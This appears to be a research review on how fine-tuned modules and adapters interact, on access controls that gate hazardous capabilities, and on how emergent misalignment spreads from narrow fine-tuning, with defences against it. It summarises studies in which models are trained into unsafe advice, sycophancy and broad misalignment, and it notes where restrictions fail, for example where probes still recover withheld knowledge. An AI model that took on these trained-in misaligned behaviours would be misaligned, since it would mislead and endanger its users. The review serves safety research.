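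An adapter can also harm performance on tasks it wasn't trained for when no other adapter is active. In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) trained separate adapters for maths, medical questions and creative writing. The base model scored 3.8% on maths. The maths adapter raised this to 14.6%, while the medical adapter lowered it to 2.4% and the writing adapter to 1.4%. Adapters trained for other tasks barely changed the medical and writing scores, although the base medical score, at 0.5%, had almost no room to fall.

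### Why separate weights can still interact

Adding a second adapter may do more than its separate effect would suggest. Li, Xiang and Guo (2026), in *Real-Time Joint Audio—Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition*, express this with a second-order approximation. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two weight updates, written as long vectors, then for small updates

L(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ L(W + Δ₁) + L(W + Δ₂) − L(W) + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

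The first three terms give the loss if the two effects add. The last term is the interaction, where H is the Hessian of the loss at the original weights.

Suppose Δ₁ is (0.2, 0) and Δ₂ is (0, 0.2). The updates change different parameters, so they are orthogonal. But if the Hessian's off-diagonal entry is 4, the interaction is 0.2 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.16. It would be zero if the effect of changing one parameter did not depend on the other.

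Li and colleagues call ordinary orthogonality "necessary, not sufficient" for the interaction to vanish. But it is not necessary in general, because two updates can overlap in a direction where the loss is flat.

Later layers can make one module's effect depend on another. In a transformer, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. Suppose that one module adds 0.6 to one coordinate of this vector and a second module adds 0.6 to another. A later unit sums the two coordinates, u₁ and u₂, and outputs only the amount above a threshold of 1:

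output = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

With either module alone, the output is max(0, 0.6 − 1) = 0. With both, it is max(0, 1.2 − 1) = 0.2. The modules share no parameters and their outputs are perpendicular, yet together they activate a unit that neither activates alone. The second-order formula would not predict this, because the unit is inactive at the original weights and very small changes leave it inactive.

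Attention can mix modules without any threshold. It multiplies a query from one token by a key from another. If one adapter changes a query from q to q + a and a second changes a key from k to k + b, the product becomes

(q + a)(k + b) = qk + ak + qb + ab

The term ab appears only when both adapters are on.

### Does orthogonality separate concepts?

In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested strict orthogonality in an image generator. They trained one adapter for each of 30 concepts and combined them in all 435 possible pairs. In each adapted layer, a random mask assigned every output coordinate to at most one of the two adapters, so their outputs were exactly orthogonal. They scaled up the remaining outputs to keep the average size the same.

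The experiment compared this method with a direct sum and with a control that masked each adapter's outputs independently. The control matters because masking damages image quality whether or not the outputs overlap. Each method produced 1,740 images. The content of the three sets was very similar by an automatic measure, with scores of 0.91 to 0.93.

Five people then chose which of two images better represented both concepts, and the majority decided each case. They preferred the direct sum to the orthogonal method in 81.3% of cases, probably because its images looked better. Between the two masked methods, they chose the orthogonal one 52.7% of the time. Strict orthogonality therefore gave almost no visible benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interaction between adapters may even improve the images.

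This does not contradict the results of Parsa and colleagues, who made the adapters' input directions orthogonal, because the masks changed only the outputs. The second adapter still responded to inputs meant for the first, and its crosstalk went into different coordinates, which later layers could mix. Zhang and colleagues also asked people about overall resemblance and did not count features that passed from one concept to the other. The experiment is good evidence against treating orthogonal outputs as separate meanings, but only in image generation.

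### Adapters that combine well

Li and colleagues found little interaction between two adapters for a model that generates video with sound. One adapter lets the model stream a video in short chunks, each based on the earlier ones. The other cuts processing steps from 50 to 4. The adapters were trained separately on the same original model, and the researchers simply added them together.

Their results include all four combinations, so it is possible to compare the measured effect with the sum of the separate effects.

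| Adapters on | Word error rate in English speech | Lip-sync score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.1% | 8.41 |
| Fewer steps | 4.7% | 8.40 |
| Streaming | 11.0% | 7.20 |
| Both | 12.7% | 7.44 |

If the effects added up, the word error rate with both adapters would be 4.7 + 11.0 − 4.1 = 11.6%, and the lip-sync score would be 7.19. The measured error rate was slightly worse than this, and the lip-sync score was slightly better. Streaming itself caused most of the degradation.

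The difference was larger in longer videos. Over 30 seconds, the similarity between the speaker's voice and how it sounded at the start fell by 41.0% with both adapters, compared with 22.3% with only the streaming adapter. The step-reducing adapter cannot stream by itself, so it has no matching figure, and the larger drop may not be due to an interaction between the adapters. But the result shows that a short test can miss a fault in a combined configuration.

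The geometry of the updates explains less than Li and colleagues' theory suggests. They compared the overlap between the two adapters with the overlap between pairs of updates from different layers. The adapters' output directions overlapped only 26% more than this baseline, but their input directions overlapped 5.7 times as much. They think adding the adapters works because the outputs are nearly orthogonal. However, when they trained the streaming adapter after the step-reducing one, the lip-sync score fell to 6.39 even though the geometry was almost the same. They attribute that failure to the training objective.

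Language models can also combine many adapters successfully. The system in *LoRA on the Go* has 260 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on a different task. For each input, it selects the 20 that respond most strongly and takes a weighted average of their outputs. The table compares this with using only the adapter that responds most strongly.

| Type of task | No adapter | One adapter | Weighted average of 20 |
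|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning | 27.3 | 43.3 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| Writing from structured data | 46.4 | 40.7 | 50.2 |
| Factual questions | 40.4 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 34.0 | 35.8 | 35.9 |

The average did better than one adapter at full strength on three types of task, about equally well on one, and worse on reasoning. Interference between selected adapters can therefore be small enough for the combination to be useful. But the weights sum to 1, so each adapter acts at about a twentieth of its full strength. This limits both its interference and its benefit, which may be why the average did worse on reasoning. The low weights also make the experiment an easier test than adding several adapters at full strength.

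### Combining restrictions

A developer can also start with a full model and weaken parts of it for particular users. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) studies what happens when several such restrictions apply to the same user.

One experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each of its 84 MLP matrices was rewritten as a product BA whose components have a fixed order, and the model was trained to keep working when some matrices used only their first few components. Each matrix has ten possible settings, so there are 10⁸⁴ configurations. A restriction lowers the settings of a few matrices.

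#### The lattice of configurations

One configuration is below another if none of its settings is higher than the other's setting for the same matrix. Under this ordering, the configurations form a lattice, so any two have a meet, which takes the lower setting for each matrix, and a join, which takes the higher. For example, if a biology restriction sets two matrices to (2, 10) and a chemistry restriction sets them to (10, 3), their meet is (2, 3) and their join is (10, 10).

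The meet is the configuration for a user who must obey both restrictions. The join concerns users with different configurations who share their answers. If both users should lack a capability, Vanagas and colleagues require it to be absent at the join as well. This standard is cautious because the users can choose the better of their two answers but cannot run the network at the join. It is also hard to satisfy because the join is the full model when two restrictions lower different matrices, as it was for three of the four joins in the main experiment.

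#### The search half and the held-out half

The researchers looked for three restrictions meant to lower accuracy on hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also tried to preserve accuracy on other subjects and keep perplexity on ordinary text to at most 1.10 times the full model's.

Before starting, they split every set of questions in half. They searched for restrictions using only the first half, then scored the chosen ones once on the second. The table shows how many points of accuracy were lost on the second half, with negative figures for gains. The related subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, which the restrictions were not supposed to affect.

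| Restrictions | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Hazardous cybersecurity | Related subjects | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.10 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 1.12 |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.18 |
| Biology and cybersecurity | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.22 |
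| Chemistry and cybersecurity | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.27 |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.37 |

The results looked much better on the search half, where the chemistry restriction lowered chemistry accuracy by 16.0 points, three times the held-out figure. Each restriction by itself also seemed to raise accuracy on the related subjects by 1.7 to 2.9 points. A search through many candidates partly selects those that did well on its own questions by luck, which does not carry over to new questions.

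The same problem distorted the results for combinations. On the search half, adding the biology restriction seemed to undo much of the chemistry restriction, because the loss of chemistry accuracy shrank from 16.0 points to 9.2. On the held-out half, the loss grew from 5.3 points to 6.9. In 180 such comparisons with a larger set of restrictions, adding another restriction weakened the original suppression in 102 cases on the search half but only 35 on the held-out half.

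#### What happens to suppression

Vanagas and colleagues prove that adding a restriction cannot weaken suppression if lowering a setting never raises accuracy. That assumption does not always hold, since lowering a single setting raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. However, at the tested meets, where restrictions are combined, accuracy on the held-out questions was never more than 2.4 points higher than under any one of the separate restrictions, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

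The restrictions were weak. The full model scored 40.1 points above chance on the held-out biology questions, and all three restrictions together removed only 6.1 of these. The cybersecurity restriction had no useful effect on its own subject. These results are evidence that weak restrictions usually do not cancel each other, but a developer could not rely on these restrictions to withhold dangerous knowledge.

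Vanagas and colleagues also trained linear probes on the restricted models' activations. The probes lost nearly as much accuracy as the models' answers did, so the restrictions seem to have affected more than the final output. But the probes could still extract much of the knowledge, and nobody tested whether fine-tuning would restore the rest. The researchers accept that the restrictions would not withstand changes to the weights.

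#### Why harmless restrictions can do damage together

A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if the right option scores higher than every other option. The margin is the right option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options. Suppose a question has a margin of 1 and two restrictions each reduce it by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the answer stays correct. Together they leave 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model gets the question wrong.

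If every question on a retained subject had this margin, each restriction alone would leave accuracy at 100%, but the two together would reduce it to zero. A developer therefore cannot use the separate accuracy losses to set a useful limit on the combined loss, and would need to measure the margins or test the combination directly.

Of 92 questions on related subjects that the model answered correctly under the biology restriction alone and under the chemistry restriction alone, it got three wrong when both applied. Combining restrictions did much more damage in SmolLM2-1.7B, the second model tested. Each of its three restrictions alone changed accuracy on unrelated subjects such as law and philosophy by at most 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

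Every combination in the table also exceeded the perplexity limit, but a search for one restriction that covered several subjects found configurations within the limit. A developer who knows in advance which restrictions a user needs should therefore search for them together.

### Controlling which modules can run

Other designs try to guarantee that only permitted modules can affect a user's answers. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues developed an early version in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2024), for companies whose employees are allowed to read different sets of documents. They trained one small adapter, or expert, on each set and used only the experts for sets that the employee had permission to access.

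Their standard was non-interference, an idea from computer security. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical in every part a user may access, and let a be the user's permissions. For every input x, the model must satisfy

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

Here M_D(a, x) is the probability distribution over outputs after training on D. A company could replace all the forbidden documents without changing the user's outputs at all.

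A system can fail this standard even with the forbidden experts switched off, because a router that learned from all the documents could still let a forbidden expert influence its choice between two permitted ones. Tiwari and colleagues therefore chose experts by comparing the user's text with summaries of the permitted documents only, and weighted each expert by how well it had predicted the user's text so far.

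In a test with GPT-2 and text from 50 Reddit communities, averaging the outputs of experts selected from all 50 gave a perplexity 38% lower than the original model's. Merging the selected experts' parameters instead lowered it by only 29%. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the text lowered it by 48% but provided no access control. Averaging outputs avoids interactions in hidden layers because each expert's calculation stays separate until the final prediction, but the model has to run once for each expert.

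#### Private experts

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, apply access control inside newer mixture-of-experts models. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B and added 16 private experts to each of two late layers. The company's software, which the user's prompt cannot change, decides whether a request may use them. Before the router chooses any experts, the software adds a mask to their scores:

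new score = router score + m

In those two layers, m is 0 for the permitted group and −∞ for the other. An authorised request can use only the private experts, and any other request can use only the original public ones. A request with missing or faulty permission data counts as unauthorised.

Huang and Singh claim that private experts never run in an unauthorised request. They tested 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated a system administrator and batches that mixed different users' requests. The scenarios produced 96 refusals, and no private expert ran in any of them. They make a separate claim that training changes only the private experts, and checks before and after training found no change in the public parameters.

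Results varied for the third claim, that private experts improve performance. The researchers trained the experts on tool use, in which a model calls other software to complete a task.

| Test | Public model | Private experts on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tasks similar to the training data | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, a separate test of tool use | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, tool use with complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% |
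| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tasks similar to the training data | 9.0% | 36.0% |

A LoRA adapter of the same size scored 70.7% on the separate test, so private experts were not much better at the task. Huang and Singh see access control as the experts' main advantage. When they added a switch to the adapter, their software still made 1,225 adapter calls during requests that should have made none, though this was only 0.04% of the number made during authorised requests. The fault lies in one piece of software. A correctly built switch should prevent these calls, but a developer has to check that it does.

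Comparing outputs is a poor way to check whether a private expert ran. In one comparison, answers to refused requests differed from the public model's answers on 99 of 100 questions, although no private expert had run. Huang and Singh note that running requests in different batches can introduce small numerical differences, so they recorded which experts ran.

#### What the guarantee excludes

The guarantee covers only the private experts. The public parameters may already contain the same skill, in which case the private experts would control access only to an improvement in it. A company that wants to withhold dangerous biology knowledge would gain little from this design if the original model had already learned the subject.

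The guarantee also doesn't cover information carried through shared attention or the residual stream. In an authorised request, a private expert changes the residual stream, and the next attention layer can store the results in a cache. If an unauthorised request reused that cache, it could benefit from the private expert without running it. Huang and Singh's software blocks this reuse, but that protection is separate from the guarantee. An authorised user could also pass an answer on to someone else.

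The experiments used only one group of private experts at a time. With two groups, such as virology and cybersecurity, the software could still control which experts run. But the permitted experts would feed the same later layers, so their effects could combine as in the threshold example.

### Access to parameters and control of function

| Design | Guarantee about access | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
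| Adapters added together | An adapter has no effect if the software really switches it off | How the active adapters affect each other |
| Ordered settings within one model | A request uses only the components that its settings allow | Whether those components still support the restricted capability or damage retained ones |
| Separate experts with non-interference | Forbidden training documents cannot affect the output | What the public model already knows, and what a user can infer from several permitted experts |
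| Private experts | No private expert runs in an unauthorised request | Whether the public model has the same skill, and how several private groups would interact |

These guarantees hold only if the software assigns the right permissions and users cannot access the weights. They do not establish how a permitted combination of modules will behave.

A developer can test a pair of modules by scoring the model with neither, with each one alone and with both. The interaction is

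I = S(both) − S(first) − S(second) + S(neither)

A value of zero means that the combined effect on that test equals the sum of the separate effects. Ten modules have only 45 pairs but 1,024 configurations, so testing every pair is much less work than testing everything. But pairwise tests can miss interactions among three or more modules. If three modules each contribute 0.4 to a unit with a threshold of 1, any two contribute 0.8 and produce no output, while all three contribute 1.2 and produce an output of 0.2. The developer therefore also needs to test each larger combination that users will receive.

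## Can the spread of a narrow change be predicted and limited?

Testing every configuration after training is slow and finds problems only after they have arisen. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one subject would rather predict how far the change will spread, and limit the spread without weakening what the model learned. Mukherjee and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on both points. They found that a trait's rate outside the training domain rises with its rate inside the domain along a fairly regular line, and that most training choices move a model along this line without changing its slope.

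### A line between two rates

The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3, OLMo 3, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. In some runs, they trained the model to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. In others, they trained it to agree excessively with the user (sycophancy) about law or medicine. They then asked questions from the training domain and from others, such as cooking and DIY, and had another model judge whether each answer showed the trait.

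To compare the rates, they used the probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the probit Φ⁻¹ runs the calculation backwards. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, 98% about 2 and 16% about −1. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the trait's rate inside the training domain and p_out is its rate in another domain. The intercept α sets the height of the line, and the slope β is the rise in the outside probit per unit of the inside probit. Rates of 0% and 100% have infinite probits, so when k of n answers showed the trait, the researchers used (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) instead of k/n.

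Suppose, with invented starting rates, that training raises the in-domain rate from 50% to 84% and the outside rate starts at 16%. The in-domain probit rises from 0 to 1, and α is −1. With a slope of 0.63, the outside probit becomes −1 + 0.63 = −0.37, a rate of about 36%. With a slope of 0.37, it becomes −0.63, or about 26%. If the in-domain rate then rises to 98%, the outside rates reach about 60% and 40%, respectively.

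For 14 pairs of domains, including all ten for unsafe advice, a single line through the results of all five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the outside probits (R² ≥ 0.9). These values somewhat overstate the strength of the relationship, because the learning rates spanned six orders of magnitude, so some models had barely changed while others had learned the trait thoroughly. Any two rates that both rise with training will correlate strongly over such a range.

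### Forecasts for a new model

Prediction is a harder test. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the outside rates of the fifth from its in-domain rates. They scored these predictions with

held-out R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the fifth model's mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the forecast did worse than always guessing the model's average. The median was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where seven of the 50 scores were negative. The typical error was about ten percentage points for both traits. A forecast with that error would distinguish a model that gives unsafe advice 60% of the time from one that gives it 20% of the time, but it would be little use to a developer who needs the rate to stay below 2%.

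A pooled line can be misleading for an individual model, such as OLMo 3. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on extreme sports and tested it on medicine, its slope was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. With a slope of 0.16, the outside rate in the illustration would rise only from 16% to about 20%.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty with prompts. They measured how much a persona attribute in the prompt, such as risk tolerance, shifted a model's answers, and how training changed those shifts. In 40 of 42 transfers between models, a pattern borrowed from another model predicted new answers less well than a single multiplier fitted to the target model, even after they rescaled the borrowed pattern to suit the target.

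The share of answers labelled bad also depends on the judge's instructions. Of the same 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY, 25.4% were labelled unsafe under the main experiment's instructions, and 4.3% were labelled misaligned under the scoring rules from the original emergent misalignment experiment. Both sets of rules produced roughly straight lines with similar slopes. With a new judge, a developer could probably rely on the shape of the relation but would have to refit its height.

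### Why most training choices stay on the line

Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step, and a low adapter rank restricts the changes that training can make, but neither did much to confine a trait to its training domain in Qwen2.5-14B. The slopes for full fine-tuning and for adapters of rank 1 to 256 differed by at most 0.13 in any test domain, and changing the weight decay also altered them by at most 0.13. These settings, like the learning rate and the length of training, lowered the outside rate mostly by reducing how well the model learned the trait.

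A simple model, which Mukherjee and colleagues do not propose, shows how such a line could arise. Suppose that training adds a push of size s towards unsafe advice, and that a question gets an unsafe answer when the push exceeds that question's threshold. If the thresholds in domain d follow a bell curve with mean t_d and standard deviation σ_d, and the push acts on that domain with strength a_d, then

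Φ⁻¹(p_d) = (a_d s − t_d) / σ_d

The equations for the training domain and the outside domain contain the same s. Eliminating it gives a straight line with slope

β = (a_out / σ_out) / (a_in / σ_in)

More training or a higher learning rate increases s and moves the model along the line. The slope changes only if something alters how strongly the push affects one domain relative to the other. The push could come from a persona or from anything else the two domains share, so the line is not evidence for the persona account over other explanations.

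An earlier result from Drake and Eberstadt does not fit this pattern well. Their higher-rank adapters wrote more insecure code but showed less broad misalignment, which departs from any single line. Drake and Eberstadt trained on code, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues trained on requests for advice that looked much like the test questions. Rank may matter more when the training and test formats differ, but neither study tested this.

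#### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a model can learn its task almost completely before it becomes broadly misaligned. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and saved each one every few steps. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, an earlier version of the model had at least 90% of the final coding performance and was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they could not save, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

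These results may be compatible with a line. On a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −3, an in-domain rate of 84% corresponds to an outside rate of about 2%, and an in-domain rate of 98% to about 16%. Stopping early would therefore keep most of the in-domain effect and avoid most of the spread, even though the model never leaves the line. Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress on the task differently, so their data do not test this explanation directly. A non-significant difference also does not rule out a small amount of misalignment.

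### Training only the later layers

Mukherjee and colleagues had more success changing the slope when they trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. The illustration uses slopes from this experiment. After training on medical advice, the slope for DIY advice was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. In Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole model, about twice the largest effect of rank or weight decay.

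A run with a lower slope can still spread more if its line starts higher. The researchers therefore matched early-layer and late-layer runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons, the late-layer run had the lower outside rate 63.2% of the time, and the median difference was only about two points. When both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, the late-layer run was lower 94.4% of the time, by a median of 28 points. Late-layer runs therefore reduce spread mainly after the model has learned the trait well. Three-quarters of the matched runs came from Qwen2.5-14B, so the size of the effect in other models is less certain.

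The reason for the depth effect is unknown. Danilov and colleagues found that role-play characters shared more features in an early layer and differed more by subject in a late one. If advice works similarly, changing the early layers would alter features that many subjects share.

A steering experiment did not support this idea. Mukherjee and colleagues added a direction for unsafe advice to one layer of Qwen2.5-14B at a time, without training the model. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. This is weak evidence against the idea, because steering the early and late layers produced so little unsafe advice that the slopes there were noisy. Still, a developer cannot use steering to find out which layers to train.

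Sycophancy was an exception to the depth effect. Training the first three layers gave nearly the same result as training the last three, with sycophancy about as frequent outside the training domain as within it. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that other domains behave like the training domain. The prompt format could also be responsible. In their sample prompts for both law and medicine, a user gives a name and then states a false belief. If the test prompts share this pattern, it could act as a cue in every domain.

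### Forecasting which prompts will change

The line needs an in-domain rate, which a developer can measure only after some training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made forecasts from the original model alone. They averaged its activations over the training prompts to get a centre μ, then measured the distance of each new prompt, with activations h, as

distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

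When tested on 822 real chat prompts, models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the centre. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply more dangerous to begin with.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well the method would work for a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted the scores of individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

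The distance measure also fails when questions are reworded. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to a question, the model's answers often became much more or less harmful, but the correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to the trained model's scores had a stronger correlation, 0.53 to 0.75, but a developer can fit it only after training the model.

The same study casts doubt on the idea of a single evil persona. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. In one version of OLMo 3 trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Models given an evil system prompt instead of training also showed no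 consistent link between distance and harm. These findings are good evidence against a persona that training activates equally across all prompts, but they are compatible with one that appears mainly when a prompt resembles the training data, as in conditional misalignment.

### Why a general solution may be easier to learn

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training a model on bad advice in one subject causes misalignment beyond that subject. Their answer, as summarised by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), is that general misalignment needs a smaller change to the parameters than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution.

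Soligo and colleagues suppressed the general solution with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. In the form that Kaczér and colleagues use, the training loss becomes

L = L_task + λ D_KL(new model, original model)

D_KL measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and is zero if they agree everywhere. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty kept misalignment from becoming general, but a little further training without it made the misalignment spread.

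They measured efficiency by the norm, or length, of the parameter update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general solution with an update of length 1 lowers the training loss as much as a narrow solution with an update of length 2. Fine-tuning starts from an update of zero and takes small steps, so it tends to reach the general solution first. A penalty on squared length would be 1 for the general solution and 4 for the narrow one.

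This argument is consistent with the line but does not explain it. If training usually finds the general solution, rates inside and outside the domain should rise together, and weight decay should not favour a narrow solution. But a smaller update does not imply a straight line on the probit scale, a slope of 0.63 rather than 0.37, or a lower slope in later layers. To explain the line, the theory would have to predict the slope for a pair of domains before anyone measured it.

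In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues offer some independent support. In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more misalignment outside the training data. They also tried 29 schedules for varying the learning rate during training, hoping to reach a narrower solution. None combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour elsewhere. All 29 used one model and one dataset of risky financial advice, so a narrow solution may be easier to reach in other settings.

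### Reducing spread without weakening the training

Changing the data may work better than changing the schedule. Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets. A good defence lowers misalignment on general questions but leaves the in-domain rate unchanged, since the aim is to limit spread without stopping the model from learning.

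| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned inside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Steering towards an evil persona during training | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% random benign examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected benign examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The selected examples reduced spread by about 95% with no loss inside the domain. To find them, the researchers compared an aligned model with models that they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets. They scored each benign example by

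score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L is the average loss per token of the answer and ε is a small constant. An example on which the misaligned models have a loss of 1.5 and the aligned model a loss of 1.0 scores about 0.5. High-scoring examples are the ones that a misaligned model predicts unusually badly, so training on them pushes against general misalignment. The researchers also discarded refusals, which had made the models' answers less coherent.

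The KL penalty nearly halved the in-domain rate, but it can also block harmless learning. On arithmetic with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so how much it interferes with learning depends on how far the new task departs from what the model already does.

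Mixing in benign examples can leave a model misaligned only under certain conditions, so this method needs a further check. Kaczér and colleagues tested for general misalignment with the eight original questions in three formats, which could miss harmful behaviour tied to legal or medical prompts. They also did only one training run per dataset and method.

A more targeted defence acts on features inside the network. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder and steering to find features in Llama 3.1 8B that control misalignment. For features that misalignment strengthens, they then added the penalty

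L_block = Σ max(0, z_new − z_original)²

where z is a feature's activity in the new or original model. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature beyond its original level. A mirrored term covers features that misalignment weakens.

On average across six training domains, this reduced misalignment by 93% and in-domain performance by about 4%, both in relative terms, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The features came from financial advice alone, so at least some of what they control is shared across subjects. After much longer fine-tuning, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. A developer relying on this method would need to keep testing as training continues.

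#### One rate can hide several changes

Most of these studies report misalignment as a single percentage. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They removed test questions from the training domain and compared most of the harmful datasets with benign answers to the same prompts. Models with nearly the same overall rate often scored very differently on individual behaviours. A trend line fitted to unsafe advice therefore cannot predict deception, and a defence that halves the overall rate may leave one behaviour unchanged.

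Superficial features of the training data can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers made the lengths comparable, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Experiments on limiting spread should therefore match the lengths of their harmful and benign answers.

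### Skills and reinforcement learning

In their one test of a skill, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Of the 22 fitted lines, 16 had an R² of at least 0.9, and later layers again gave lower slopes. Lower slopes are a disadvantage here, since a developer would want the skill to spread. The model could presumably answer questions about a passage before fine-tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about capabilities that a model lacks.

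There is a larger gap in the evidence on reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues and Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers. Kaczér and colleagues ran a small reinforcement learning experiment on maths, but it tested whether the defences obstructed learning, not whether they limited spread. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. When the defence was a strong push towards an evil persona during training, accuracy fell to 38%, while adding benign examples did no harm. A defence that works well in supervised fine-tuning can thus severely obstruct learning when the model has to learn from its own attempts.

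To fill both gaps, a researcher could train copies of the same models on one trait and two new skills, using supervised fine-tuning for some and reinforcement learning for others. The trait could be unsafe medical advice. One skill could be reading an invented cipher that appears only in medical texts, although its rule would work equally well for recipes. The other could be recalling invented medical facts, which would not help with cooking. Every copy would first need the same short round of supervised training, because reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that the model never gives.

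The researcher would save each model at many points during training and plot its scores in medicine against its scores in cooking, with a never-trained baseline for each skill. If reinforcement learning and supervised training produced the same line for the trait, a developer could predict spread from the in-domain rate under either method. If the lines differed, the developer would need to calibrate each method separately. If the points were loosely scattered, the in-domain rate would not be enough to predict spread.

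The cipher would probably spread almost completely and the facts hardly at all. If so, no single slope would hold for all capabilities, because the slope would depend on how much of the skill the two domains share. The researcher could repeat the runs with only the last three layers trainable, and compare them at equal medical scores, to test whether restricting training to those layers limits the spread of a new skill as it does for unsafe advice. The researcher should also record the forecasts for one model before testing it, since a line that fits four models well can still fit the fifth badly.
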